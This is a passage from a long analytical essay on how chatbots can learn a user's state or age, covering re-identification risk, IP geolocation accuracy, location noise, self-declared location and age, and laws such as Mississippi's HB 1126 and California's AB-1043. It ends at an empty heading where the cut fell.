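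Sweeney's counting rule probably explains part of the difference between her figure and Golle's. Golle assumed that birthdays fall at random, so some people share a birthday and some dates have none. If 365 men born in the same year live in one ZIP code, the chance that a particular man shares his birthday with none of the others is (364/365)^364, or about 37%. Under Sweeney's rule, all 365 would count as unique, so Golle's figure is safer to use.

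| Facts known, in addition to sex | Share of Americans who are unique (Golle) |
|---|---|
| ZIP code and full date of birth | 63.3% |
| County and full date of birth | 14.8% |
| ZIP code and year of birth | 0.2% |
| County and year of birth | 0.0% |

Reducing the date of birth to a year protects far more people than replacing the ZIP code with a county. With the ZIP code and only the year of birth, the median anonymity set for people under 50 was 200. With the county and full date of birth, 43.6% of people were in a set of five or fewer, so counting only people who are unique understates the exposure.

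Even when a combination of facts is unique to one person, an observer can name that person only by finding a list that connects the facts to a name. Sweeney later tried this on volunteers who had published their DNA data without their names. According to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), about 579 of the 1,130 profiles she reviewed gave a ZIP code, date of birth and sex. Using voter rolls and other public records, she put names to 241 of those 579, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, if nicknames counted. The Future of Privacy Forum responded in *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* that her work was important but did not discredit removing identities in general.

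That defense weakens as the number of known facts grows. In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) built a statistical model that estimates how likely a match is to be the right person, even when the data cover only a fraction of the population. They estimated that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans. A chatbot that remembers past conversations may easily hold 15 such facts about a regular user, and the user's state then adds to a record that already identifies them.

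### Repeated readings

People move, so a log of their locations reveals much more than any one entry. In *Unique in the Crowd*, De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people, with locations recorded to the nearest antenna and times to the hour. Four random points from a person's record were enough to single out 95% of the people. Uniqueness fell roughly as the tenth root of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser would reduce it by only about a fifth. De Montjoye and colleagues concluded that even coarse datasets offer little anonymity.

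Critics replied that such figures come from small datasets, and that people blend into larger ones. One critic, Khaled El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of around 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested the critics' claim with three months of records from a million people. Three points singled out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000 and still singled out 93% of the full million. When they applied El Emam's method to a sample of 200,000, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of the million, but the true figure was about 70%.

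Their model estimates that four points would single out 93% of people in a country of 60 million. That number is an extrapolation. The lower bound they could prove is 22%, which rises to 87% with five points.

The share of people who can be singled out also depends on how much they use their phones. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of phone users in Shenzhen, and that more points raised the figure only to about 80%. It also reports that only 37% of Shenzhen's users called frequently, against 80% in the United States. A person who seldom makes calls leaves few points to match. By the same logic, someone who asks a chatbot one question a month is harder to single out than someone who talks to it all day.

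These studies used locations accurate to about a kilometer, but even a log of states can identify someone who travels. Suppose a chatbot records the user's state with every conversation, and one user's log shows Connecticut for most of the year, Montana on one weekend in May and Hawaii during one week of August. If one Connecticut resident in 1,000 was in Montana that weekend, and one in 200 was in Hawaii that week, about 18 people fit the log, assuming the trips are independent. The two trips added nearly 18 bits of identifying information, while the hundreds of Connecticut entries added almost nothing after the first.

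Finer logs also show how a person lives, because a phone's location is usually home overnight and work or school on weekday mornings. Farzanehfar and colleagues list earlier research that used location records to predict people's income, sleeping hours and friends. A system that needs only the current state can avoid most of this by overwriting the old value instead of adding to a log.

### Adding noise to a location

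A system can make a location coarser by rounding it to a state or a city, or by reporting a false location near the true one. *Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) shows how to do the second with a mathematical guarantee. It adapts differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics that limits what anyone can learn about one individual in the data.

Let K(x)(Z) be the probability that a phone at the true location x reports a point somewhere in the area Z. The method satisfies ε-geo-indistinguishability if, for any two locations x and x′ and any area Z,

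K(x)(Z) ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · K(x′)(Z)

where d is the distance between the two locations. When x and x′ are close together, the right-hand factor is near 1, so the report is almost equally likely from either place and the observer can hardly tell which is true. When they are far apart, the factor is large and the observer may be able to tell them apart easily.

The parameter ε sets how quickly protection fades with distance, and a smaller ε means more privacy. In the main example, a user in a Paris café wants to find nearby restaurants without revealing which café they are in. Andrés and colleagues allow a factor of 4 for places 200 meters apart, which makes ε equal to ln(4)/0.2, or about 6.9 per kilometer. The factor rises to 16 at 400 meters and 1,024 at a kilometer, so the restaurant service can tell that the user is in Paris rather than London but learns little about which street they are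 on.

The phone produces the false location by picking a random direction and a random distance. The probability that the distance is at most r is 1 − (1 + εr)e^(−εr). With the Paris setting, the reported point lies within 390 meters of the user 75% of the time and within 690 meters 95% of the time.

The phone then requests all restaurants within about a kilometer of the false point and shows the user only those within 300 meters of the true one. The wider search covers that entire 300-meter area at least 95% of the time and uses about 318 kilobytes of extra data.

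The guarantee weakens with use. If the phone adds fresh noise to each of n reports, the combined protection is only nε-geo-indistinguishability. An observer who averages 100 reports sent from the same home could typically locate it to within about 35 meters. Side knowledge can also defeat the noise. Andrés and colleagues give the example of an observer who already knows that the user is at an airport, in which case a report that reveals only the city may reveal the exact place.

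Noise suits the restaurant search because a small error does little harm. A list centered a few streets away still contains most of the right restaurants, and the phone can discard the wrong ones. A small error near a legal border can do more harm. In Bristol, where the line between Virginia and Tennessee runs down State Street, moving a user across the road changes which state's law applies. With the Paris setting, a user 100 meters from a straight border would appear on the wrong side about 30% of the time, and a user 500 meters away about 3% of the time.

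Hiding the user's town takes much more noise. If the factor of 4 applied to places 20 kilometers apart instead of 200 meters, a user 10 kilometers from the border would appear in the wrong state 30% of the time. Connecticut is only about 110 kilometers from north to south, so such errors would affect much of the state.

For a legal rule, the phone should send only the rule group instead. That reveals the group with certainty but adds no errors of its own. For some rules, the phone needn't send even the group. An app could hold every state's reminder interval and apply the right one itself, much as the phone filters restaurants.

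### What bits leave out

The number of bits a fact reveals measures how much it narrows down who someone could be, not how much harm it can do. A birthday reveals 8.5 bits and seldom endangers anyone. Membership in a persecuted minority that makes up a quarter of a country's population reveals only 2 bits, but disclosing it could be fatal for some members.

A large anonymity set may not help either. If 200 phones are in a mosque during Friday prayers, an observer who sees one of them may be unable to tell which of the 200 people owns it, but still learns that the owner was at the mosque, because all 200 were.

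The measure is also of little use when the recipient already knows who the user is. Many chatbot users have an account with an email address or a payment card. Learning that such a user is in Connecticut doesn't help the provider identify them, but it tells the provider where a named person is. The measure is more useful for recipients who don't have the name, such as an outside firm that looks up locations or a thief who obtains a log without the account details. The same 6.5 bits may be harmless or dangerous depending on who receives them, as Nissenbaum's account of privacy would predict.

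American regulators have addressed these harms in cases about data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. In a 2022 complaint against the broker Kochava, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that a sample of the company's data, which contained no names, was enough to trace a phone from a women's reproductive health clinic to a single-family home. The FTC said the phone's presence at one location on at least three evenings in a week suggested its owner's routine.

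In January 2024 the FTC announced a settlement with another broker, X-Mode Social, and its successor Outlogic. The agency alleged that X-Mode had sold precise locations that buyers could use to track people's visits to medical clinics, places of worship and domestic abuse shelters. According to the complaint, X-Mode had also agreed to supply a clinical research company with data on people around Columbus, Ohio, who had visited certain kinds of doctors' offices and then a pharmacy.

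The settlement bars the company from selling or sharing sensitive location data and requires it to keep a list of sensitive places. Places are listed for their purpose, such as medical care or worship, regardless of how many people go there. A chatbot that receives only the word "Connecticut" holds no location data that such a list would cover, but one that receives exact coordinates and works out the state on its own servers may also hold a record of a user's visit to a clinic.

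## Reading location from the network or the device

A chatbot that needs to know only which state a user is in, such as Connecticut, can find out without asking the user. Every request arrives with an internet address, which can be used to estimate where the device is, a method called *IP geolocation*. A phone or laptop can also determine its own position, often to within a few meters, and share it if the user agrees.

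Both methods locate a device at one moment, so they suit norms that depend on presence better than norms that depend on residence.

### How an IP address becomes a place

A website can't send a page to a device without its IP address, so the provider receives the address whether or not it wants to know the location. Unlike a landline number, the address contains no country or area code. Providers therefore rely on databases from companies such as MaxMind and IPinfo. APNIC's *Where are you?* (2025), from the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, describes how these companies work:

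1. A regional registry gives a block of addresses to a network operator and records the operator's country. That is the country of the head office, and the operator may use the addresses elsewhere.
2. The operator may publish a geofeed, a text file that lists the country, region and city for each part of the block. No authority checks whether the entries are true.
3. The database company adds clues of its own. For example, the names of network equipment often include airport codes, and the time a signal takes to return limits how far away a device can be.
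4. The company weighs the clues and assigns one location to each range of addresses.
5. The provider finds the range that contains the user's address and reads off the location.

Timing limits how far away a device can be, because a signal travels about 204 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond. *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (Marques and Gasser, 2026) uses this speed to test these databases. If a signal's round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the device is at most 1,020 kilometers away. Measurements from several cities give a circle around each city, and the device must be where the circles overlap. Busy equipment delays signals and makes the circles larger, so timing is better for ruling places out than for finding the right one.

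Most of the problems come from the fourth step, which assigns the same location to everyone in an address range, even if the operator has spread those addresses over half a country.

The databases also differ in what they are meant to locate. According to APNIC, MaxMind aims to locate the person using the device, while Akamai, which delivers web content from servers near the user, aims to locate the point where the traffic joins the public internet. A provider that needs to apply local law should use a database that aims to locate the person.

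### Accuracy by country, state and city

IP geolocation usually gets the country right. In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) checked four databases against 37,302 observations from 175 countries. They knew the true locations because the connections belonged to schools or to volunteers who host measuring devices. Each database put fewer than 1% of the observations in the wrong country. The mistakes came in clusters, such as 167 satellite connections in Fiji that two of the databases placed in the United States.

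Marques and Gasser found more errors with a different test, which used signal timing to detect physically impossible locations. On one day in June 2026, the four databases' country estimates passed for 94% to 99% of addresses in the older IPv4 format, but only 81% to 89% in the newer IPv6 format. Many of those addresses belonged to network equipment rather than to people, so the results are weak evidence of how often a chatbot's users would appear in the wrong country. An estimate can also pass the test and still be wrong. Marques and Gasser both work for IPinfo, whose database did best.

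Accuracy falls quickly below the country level:

| Level | Nabi and colleagues | MaxMind's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Wrong for fewer than 1% of observations | 99.8% right |
| US state | Not measured | About 80% right |
| City | Median error of 3–16 km on fixed lines and 179–207 km on mobile networks | 66% right in the US, within 50 km |

The company's figures come from MaxMind's *Geolocation accuracy*. For other countries, MaxMind's *IP geolocation accuracy* gives typical accuracy ranges of 55% to 80% for a state or province and 20% to 75% for a city. A seller has little reason to understate its accuracy, so 80% should worry anyone who has to apply a state law. A typical error on a mobile network could also easily place a user on the wrong side of the border in a state as small as Connecticut.

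Results are better on home connections in large cities. In *GPS-Based Geolocation of Consumer IP Addresses*, Saxon and Feamster (2021) used smartphone GPS readings to check two companies' databases around New York, Chicago and Philadelphia. On fixed lines, the best database had median errors of 2.6 to 4.0 kilometers. Airbnb, which uses IP geolocation to personalize its site, reports in *Proximity Features* (2026) that its data match the user's city about 80% of the time. About 15% of addresses map to different coordinates on different days, because internet providers reassign them.

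Accuracy is much worse in other places. Nabi and colleagues counted errors of more than 100 kilometers as failures, and found failure rates of 66% to 72% in Africa and 53% to 61% in Asia, against 9% to 20% in Europe. The true rates may be even higher, because they left out any address that appeared at more than one school or measuring device. Those addresses probably belonged to shared gateways or VPNs, which many ordinary users connect through.

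A provider can't easily fix these errors by paying for a commercial database. When Nabi and colleagues replaced one company's free database with its commercial version, the overall median error fell from 19 to 17 kilometers, but the mobile error stayed at 186.

A provider also can't fully rely on a database's own accuracy estimates to identify which entries are weak. MaxMind publishes an "accuracy radius" with each location. Saxon and Feamster found that entries with a small radius were more precise in Chicago. But in the worldwide test by Nabi and colleagues, 51% of the locations were wrong by more than the stated radius, and a tenth were wrong by more than ten times the radius.

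### Phones, roaming, satellites and VPNs

Mobile carriers make many phones share one public address and route their traffic through central gateways. Nabi and colleagues found that about 70% of the mobile address ranges in the databases covered places more than 100 kilometers apart, although a database can list only one location for each range.

Around New York, a network location lookup can place a user in the wrong state. In Saxon and Feamster's data from 2020, a free MaxMind database placed 87% of T-Mobile location reports from the region at two points, one for New York and one for Newark, New Jersey. It located only 18% of devices within 10 kilometers of their true position. A chatbot that relied on this lookup could apply New York's new law to a teenager in New Jersey, or fail to apply it to one in Brooklyn.

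When a phone roams abroad, its operator may route its traffic through the home network before it reaches the internet. IPinfo's *How Mobile Roaming Breaks IP Geolocation* identifies 303 ranges of IPv4 addresses where operators probably do this. The German retiree on her weekend in Portugal might therefore still appear to be in Spain, and an AI system that relied on her IP address could give her the Spanish speed limit.

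Satellite internet has a similar effect. Starlink serves many of its French users through ground links in Germany, Italy or the UK. According to APNIC, the company's geofeed seems to give the location customers provided when they signed up. If a customer travels with the equipment, that location is a better guide to where they live than to where they are. An aircraft with Starlink keeps the same IP addresses throughout a flight, even if it lands on another continent.

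A virtual private network (VPN) sends the user's traffic through a server somewhere else, so websites receive only that server's address. Some people use a VPN to appear to be in another country. Others use one because their employer requires it, and may not realize that it changes their apparent location.

Privacy relays also hide the IP address, but they can preserve some of the location. Apple's iCloud Private Relay, for example, lets subscribers choose whether websites see their general area or only their country and time zone. Country and time zone are enough to look up the drinking age in France but not a US state's reminder interval, although the database may return a state anyway.

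Accuracy and privacy conflict when a system locates users by IP address. An address that belongs to one home for months is easy to locate and may identify the household. Sharing an address among thousands of phones prevents it from identifying anyone, but also makes it hard to locate. APNIC points out that the address itself doesn't show a website whether it is shared.

*IPvSeeYou* (2022) showed that some IPv6 addresses contain a hardware identifier from the home router, which an outsider can use to find the home's street. A provider should therefore treat a stored IP address as potentially precise location data, even if the provider has only used it to look up the user's state.

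### When a 95% accurate lookup flags the wrong people

Suppose a rule applies in one state that has 1% of a chatbot's American users, and the provider's lookup identifies the right state 95% of the time. For simplicity, assume the errors are spread evenly across the other 49 states.

Of 10,000 users, 100 are in the state. The lookup correctly flags 95 of them and misses 5. It also puts 5% of the other 9,900 users, or 495 people, in the wrong state, and one in 49 of these, or about 10 people, are wrongly placed in this state. The lookup therefore flags 105 users, about 10% of whom are somewhere else.

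| Accuracy of the lookup | Inside and flagged | Inside but missed | Outside but flagged | Share of flagged users who are outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 5 | 10 | 10% |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 40 | 34% |

The second row uses MaxMind's own accuracy estimate for US states. At that accuracy, a third of the people the provider applies the rule to are outside the state, and a fifth of the people it was meant for don't get it.

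Real errors aren't spread evenly. Suppose the lookup is 95% accurate overall, but a carrier routes some of New York's phones through a gateway in Connecticut, so one in ten New York users appears to be there. New York has about 6% of the US population, or 600 of the 10,000 users. The gateway would add about 60 people to the Connecticut list, and around 40% of the people on that list would then be outside the state.

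*Differences in Online Course Usage and IP Geolocation Bias* (2019) found that IP geolocation errors in the United States grow in poorer and more sparsely populated areas. A national average can therefore make a lookup seem more reliable than it is for a poor, rural state such as Mississippi.

The harm from a location error depends on what the provider does with the result. An hourly reminder does little harm to an adult outside the state who gets it by mistake. The same error is much more serious if the provider demands identity documents or refuses service.

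### Bluesky in Mississippi

The social network Bluesky tested this on the public in August 2025. Mississippi's House Bill 1126, signed in April 2024, requires social platforms to make commercially reasonable efforts to verify the age of everyone who opens an account, and minors need a parent's consent.

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the law, and a federal judge stopped it from taking effect. Route Fifty's *Bluesky blocks access in Mississippi, citing free speech and privacy concerns* reports that an appeals court allowed enforcement in July 2025. On 14 August the Supreme Court declined to intervene while the case continued. Justice Kavanaugh agreed with that result, although he thought the law was probably unconstitutional.

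Eight days later, Bluesky blocked every IP address that appeared to be in Mississippi. Bluesky explained in *Our Response to Mississippi’s Age Assurance Law* (2025) that the law would have required it to collect sensitive information from all its users in the state and track which ones were children. Fines could reach $10,000 per user. The company said its small team couldn't spare the resources to build the necessary systems.

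The block soon affected people outside Mississippi. Gülen (2025) reported in *Bluesky blocks access in Mississippi over HB 1126 law* that some mobile carriers were routing their customers' traffic through servers in the state. The next day Bluesky's chief technology officer, Paul Frazee, said the company was working on an update to its location detection that it hoped would fix some of the errors.

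The block also missed some people inside the state. One resident told the Mississippi Free Press that Bluesky still worked when she used her phone's mobile data instead of Wi-Fi. Four of the six Mississippi users the newspaper interviewed had used a VPN, and others found different apps that connect to the same network. These methods took little effort, though six interviews are too few to show how common they were.

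Dreamwidth, a small blogging site, also responded to the law by blocking Mississippi addresses. EFF (2025) reported that Dreamwidth saw the possible fines as a threat to its existence. Nextdoor, a network for neighbors, instead stopped people under 18 in the state from creating accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bluesky’s Mississippi Exit Highlights Cost of Age Verification*.

Bluesky reopened in Mississippi on 8 December, but only to adults who prove their age. They give an outside service their name, address and date of birth, then supply a credit card, a photo of an identity document or the last four digits of their social security number. Bluesky said it still refused to track children's online activity, although the law requires it to.

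The block used only an address that Bluesky already received, so it took away almost none of users' privacy, but it denied the service to every adult in the state. The age checks restored the service to adults who were willing to identify themselves. They also made location errors more harmful, because a user in Alabama whose carrier's routing makes them appear to be in Mississippi may now have to hand over identity data under a law that doesn't apply to them.

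### VPN use after the UK's age checks

People in the UK changed their apparent location on a larger scale after 25 July 2025, when services there had to begin checking users' ages before showing them pornography and some other harmful content. Proton VPN said its UK sign-ups rose by more than 1,400% within hours. Ofcom, the UK regulator, later estimated that the number of daily VPN users roughly doubled by mid-August, then fell back substantially by November.

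Proton's figure sounds more dramatic than it is because it is a percentage increase over an hourly baseline that the company didn't publish. Proton also profits from the attention, and a sign-up doesn't show that someone kept using the service. Ofcom's estimate is more useful because it follows daily use over several months, but it can't show how many of the new users were children, or how many wanted to avoid an age check rather than protect their privacy. Neither figure gives the share of visitors to any particular site who evaded its checks.

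APNIC puts the number of regular VPN users worldwide at about 1.75 billion, a third of everyone online, in its account of GeoComply, which sells location checks. Even if that figure is too high, a provider can't assume that a VPN user is trying to evade the law. A person in London who connects through a server in Utah switches from one set of rules to another, possibly without meaning to.

### Location from the device itself

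A phone with a clear view of the sky can use satellite signals to find its position to within about five meters. Indoors, it can use nearby Wi-Fi access points and mobile towers instead. The phone sends their identifiers to a company that keeps a map of them, such as Apple or Google, and uses the known positions to estimate its own. In tests of an iPhone, *Decoding What iOS Location Services Send to Apple* (2026) found that a Wi-Fi access point's identifier can place the phone within tens of meters, and a mobile tower's within hundreds of meters, if Apple knows where the access point or tower is.

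These methods are accurate enough to tell which side of almost any state border a user is on, but they reveal the user's location to the maker of the operating system as well as to the chatbot. To turn coordinates into an address, the iPhone sent Apple a precise location and received a street address. With location services off, the phone sent no location information more precise than the city, except that it still sent Apple the identifier of the Wi-Fi access point it was using.

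An app or website must ask permission before reading the device's location. Since 2020, iPhones have let users choose to share only an approximate location with an app, and Android added the same option in 2021. Android's approximate location is accurate to about three square kilometers.

An "approximate" location is still far more precise than most legal rules require. Connecticut, for example, is several thousand times larger than three square kilometers. An area of that size has about 8,000 residents in Hartford but only 30 in countryside with ten people per square kilometer, where the setting hides little more than which house a user is in.

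Determining the rule group on the device and sending only that would avoid this exposure, but the provider would have to trust what the device sends.

APNIC describes a similar proposal for IP addresses, in which a relay between the user and the website looks up the address and forwards only the resulting location. This hides the address from the website, but the location is no more accurate than the database the relay uses, so errors near borders remain.

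Permission is also a limited safeguard. A browser that shares the device's location gives the website coordinates accurate to a few meters, and nothing in the technology stops the website from keeping or selling them. People who see many permission requests may approve them without thinking. APNIC cites researchers who found up to 1,325 Android apps that collected data even after users had refused permission.

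### What betting companies collect to enforce a border

Each US state decides whether to allow online betting, and betting companies must establish that a customer is physically in a state where the bet is legal, even when the customer has a reason to cheat. Some states also have rules that follow the boundaries of tribal land, and IP geolocation is much too coarse to detect those boundaries.

GPS is precise enough, but users can fake it. APNIC reports that people have downloaded apps for this purpose tens of millions of times. A company that wants to catch them has to compare several signals:

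| Signal | What it adds |
|---|---|
| GPS coordinates | A precise position, if the user hasn't altered it |
| Names and signal strengths of nearby Wi-Fi networks | A second position, which is harder to fake along with the first |
| IP address | A rough location, and sometimes evidence of a VPN |
| The device's local time | A check that the time zone fits the other signals |

The company therefore collects enough data to find a customer's home, even though it only needs to know whether the customer is in a particular state. It can't rely on the phone to work out the state and send only the result, because it is trying to detect customers who have tampered with their phones. Preventing cheating conflicts with data minimization, since a provider has to learn more about users it trusts less.

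The expense may be reasonable when money is at stake and a regulator can punish mistakes. APNIC observes that users often value hiding their location more than a provider values learning it, but that large fines give the provider more reason to learn it. New York's penalties for chatbot companies could have this effect. Yet few teenagers would fake their GPS coordinates to avoid an hourly reminder, and scanning their home Wi-Fi to enforce it would do more harm than it prevented.

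### What ChatGPT and Duck.ai do with location

Chatbots already use IP geolocation, mainly to find local information. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may estimate a user's country, state or city from their IP address. If someone in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, it may send an outside search provider the query "top restaurants San Francisco". OpenAI says it may share this general location with search providers, but not the IP address or account information.

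Sharing the device's own location with ChatGPT is off by default. Users can allow it once or while they are using the app, and on phones they may be able to share an approximate location instead of a precise one. Parents who have set up parental controls can turn location sharing off for a teenager.

OpenAI says ChatGPT doesn't separately store the user's precise location outside the conversation and its context. But if ChatGPT recommends three nearby cafés, their names stay in the chat history until the user deletes them, and anyone who reads the list can work out roughly where the user was. ChatGPT removes the user's precise position from saved maps but keeps the maps. ChatGPT may also pass the location to companies that supply business listings or weather reports.

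Duck.ai, a service from the search company DuckDuckGo, acts as an intermediary between users and models from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. By default, it gives the models only the date, the user's time zone and whether to use metric or American units. DuckDuckGo guesses the user's region from the IP address, which it says it doesn't save or pass on. Users can turn on a setting that also shares their city. DuckDuckGo says it discards the guessed city after adding it to the model's instructions.

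The default gives only a coarse location for most users, but not for all. The Eastern time zone covers nearly half of all Americans, so it does little to distinguish a teenager in Connecticut from one in Georgia or New York. Hawaii has a time zone almost to itself, so a user there who shares only the time zone and American units effectively reveals their state.

Both companies offer location as a way to make answers more relevant, and it can be less accurate for that purpose than for applying a law. A user can easily spot a restaurant list for the wrong city and correct it at once, but a tenant who gets the deposit deadline for the wrong state may not notice until the landlord disputes it. OpenAI advises people whose local results are wrong to include their city, neighborhood or postal code in the question. The tenant would usually need to name only the state.

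## Taking the user's word

A tenant who names a state gives the chatbot a *self-declared fact*, one taken from the user's own statement without proof. Users lose little privacy this way, because they reveal only what they choose to. Declarations also work when a VPN or a mobile carrier hides the user's location. But users can lie, joke or misunderstand the question. How much this matters depends on how the chatbot uses the statement and on what the user could gain from a false one.

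### Reporting a fact or creating one

A user who says "I live in Ohio" is reporting a fact and could be wrong. But when two companies write "English law governs this contract", the clause itself makes English law apply, wherever the companies are.

*Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), usually called Rome I, is the EU's main statute on which country's law governs a contract. Article 3 lets the parties choose that law. Their choice must be stated outright or be clear from the contract or the circumstances. It can cover all or part of the contract, and the parties can change it later. They need no connection with the country they pick, so a Danish shipowner and a Korean shipyard can choose English law.

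The power to choose which law governs a contract is weaker where the choice would remove someone's protection. If everything else about a contract is connected with one country, choosing a foreign law doesn't free the parties from that country's mandatory rules. Article 6 of the Rome I Regulation also protects consumers when a trader directs its business at their country. In *Verein für Konsumenteninformation v Amazon EU* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a clause applying Luxembourg law to Austrian customers is unfair if it leads them to believe that only Luxembourg law applies, because they keep the mandatory protections of Austrian law. The same limit applies to a chatbot provider that directs its business at EU consumers under terms that select California law.

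Inheritance law allows a narrower choice. The German retiree in Spain can put her estate under German law with a sentence in her will, but Article 22 of the Succession Regulation lets her choose only the law of a country whose nationality she holds when she makes the choice or when she dies.

Her choice affects how much her children are guaranteed to inherit. Most of Spain reserves two-thirds of an estate for the children, while German law gives a disinherited child a claim to half of what the child would have received without a will. She can't choose English law, which guarantees adult children no fixed share. EU legislators limited the choice to the law of a person's nationality partly to stop people from picking a law to disinherit their relatives.

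A choice of law can fail even when it is permitted. In 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the estate of a British man who had lived in Germany, chosen English law in his will and left nothing to his adopted son. The court refused to apply English law to the son's claim, because leaving him without a guaranteed share conflicted with basic principles of German law. The retiree's sentence about German law also has no effect unless she is German, and someone could misreport her nationality.

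A chatbot can use the same distinction when it asks users questions. "Which state's rules would you like to see?" invites a choice, and no answer to it can be false. It also reveals less about the user than "Where do you live?" would. The provider needs a report only when a rule applies to users whatever they prefer, as New York's chatbot law does to minors in the state. (A statement of religion can do some of both, since in some communities declaring one's faith is part of joining.)

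A user's honest answer can still lead to the wrong rule if the chatbot asks for the wrong fact. A student from Ohio who rents an apartment in Michigan may truthfully say that she lives in Ohio, and then be given Ohio's deadline for returning a security deposit instead of Michigan's. The chatbot should ask where the apartment is.

### How many children declare a false age

The best evidence on false declarations concerns children. Most large social networks require users to be at least 13, and for years many asked only for a date of birth. A study by the polling firm Yonder, published by Ofcom, estimated that 47% of children aged 8 to 15 with a social media profile had a declared age of 16 or more. Among those aged 8 to 17, 32% had a declared age of 18 or more. Ofcom found that even among those aged 8 to 12, nearly a quarter appeared to be adults.

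In November 2024, the BBC reported a lower Ofcom figure, with 22% of those aged 8 to 17 appearing to be adults. The fall may not be real, because Ofcom changed some of its questions in 2023 to account for users who had adjusted the age on their profile after signing up. Ofcom also treats its estimates as minimums.

Many of these children probably never claimed to be adults. Ofcom gives the example of Adam, who is 8 and says he is 13 to open an account. The age on his profile stays five years ahead of his real age, so it reaches 18 when he is 13, and he gets access to adult content. Some children pick a much earlier date of birth. One mother told Ofcom that the algorithm might be treating her 11-year-old son like a 42-year-old.

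A provider that reuses an old declaration may act on a lie that a child told for another reason. Asking again would help only if the child now had less reason to lie.

Parents often help children misstate their age. In *Why parents help their children lie to Facebook about age* (2011), boyd, Hargittai and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14. About two-thirds of the parents whose child had joined Facebook before turning 13 had helped create the account. The survey is old, but it is a reason to be cautious about any system that relies on parents to enter a child's age.

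False declarations can defeat a rule even when nearly all declarations are true. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users, 1,000 of them are under 18, and 32% of those minors say they are adults. If every adult answers truthfully, 97% of all declarations are correct, and only 3% of the users who claim to be adults are minors. But a rule meant to protect minors would still miss 320 of the 1,000, so the provider should measure the error rate within the group the rule is for.

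### Locations in social media profiles

People give false locations for different reasons. For *Tweets from Justin Bieber's Heart* (2011), Hecht, Hong and colleagues read the location field in 10,000 Twitter profiles and found a real place, usually a city, in 66% of them. Another 18% were blank, and 16% held something else, such as a joke or a reference to a celebrity. The researchers didn't check whether people were in the places they named, so the share of accurate locations may be lower than 66%.

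When Hecht and colleagues ran location entries that weren't real places through a common tool for finding coordinates, it returned a location for more than four-fifths of them, placing "Middle Earth" in Texas. A chatbot avoids this problem if it offers a list of states that includes an option not to answer.

Users can also profit from giving a false location. An American identity, for example, can bring a political account followers and money. In November 2025 the social network X began to show the country in which each account was based, and users soon found popular accounts whose owners presented themselves as American but appeared to be in countries such as Nigeria and Bangladesh. X admitted that some of its locations were wrong, so the episode doesn't show how many owners lied.

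Twitter users in 2011 had almost no reason to fill in the field accurately, and some X account owners had a reason to falsify it. A tenant asking when a deposit is due has a much better reason to tell the truth than either group.

### California's age signal

California has built a statewide system on self-declared age. The California Legislature's *AB-1043 Age verification signals* (2025), also called the Digital Age Assurance Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It works in four steps:

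1. Someone sets up an account on a phone or computer. The operating system asks an adult user, or the parent or guardian of a younger one, for the user's age, date of birth or both. The act doesn't require proof.
2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. When the user downloads and launches an app, the app's developer must request the bracket.
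4. The developer must treat the bracket as the main evidence of the user's age and use it to comply with other laws.

The developer must not rely on the age bracket if it has "clear and convincing" information of its own that the user's age is different. A chatbot provider may have this information more often than the maker of a calculator app, because users tell chatbots about their lives. Developers can't ask for more information than the act requires, or share the bracket for unrelated purposes.

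For devices that people set up before 2027, operating system providers have until 1 July to offer the age question. Until then, Mondaq's *Update Your App (Again)* points out, developers will have signals for only some users. The state attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. An operating system provider that makes a good-faith effort to comply isn't liable if the signal is wrong. No one is liable under the act when a different person uses the device, such as a child who borrows a parent's tablet.

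The legislature amended the act before it took effect. The original text defined a "user" as a child, although one of the four age brackets is for adults. According to CalMatters' *AB 1856* (2026), the amendment deletes that definition and forbids anyone to request a signal unless a law requires it. CyberInsider reports that, after complaints from Linux developers and EFF, the amendment also excludes qualifying distributors of open-source software from the duties of operating system providers.

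A 14-year-old who sends the age bracket reveals about 4.6 bits of identifying information, compared with nearly 15 for a full date of birth. An adult reveals less than half a bit. But if an app requests the bracket at every launch and someone opens it daily, the developer can learn that user's birthday from the day the bracket changes. The operating system could hide the date by delaying the change by a random amount of time, but it would report the wrong bracket until the delay ended.

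### What a company has to know

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the main US federal law on children's data, restricts what companies can collect from children under 13 without a parent's consent. It applies to services directed at children, and to other services only if they have "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* explains that a ticked box has been enough for a company to treat a user as 13 or over. General services therefore had little reason to check users' ages more closely.

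California's privacy law is somewhat stricter. It treats a business that willfully disregards a consumer's age as if it knew the age, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The new act goes further, because a developer that receives a signal with a user's age bracket legally has actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal. That knowledge covers every version of the app, so a chatbot provider that receives a signal on a user's phone showing that they are a minor can't treat them as an adult on its website.

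Mondaq concludes that companies will find it "functionally impossible" to argue that they don't know whether their users are children. This is true for children whose declared age is correct, but the act does little to prevent false declarations. If a 12-year-old's phone reports that the user is an adult, the developer has actual knowledge of the wrong age, and it can rely on that signal unless its own information clearly contradicts it.

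### Is a declared age good enough?

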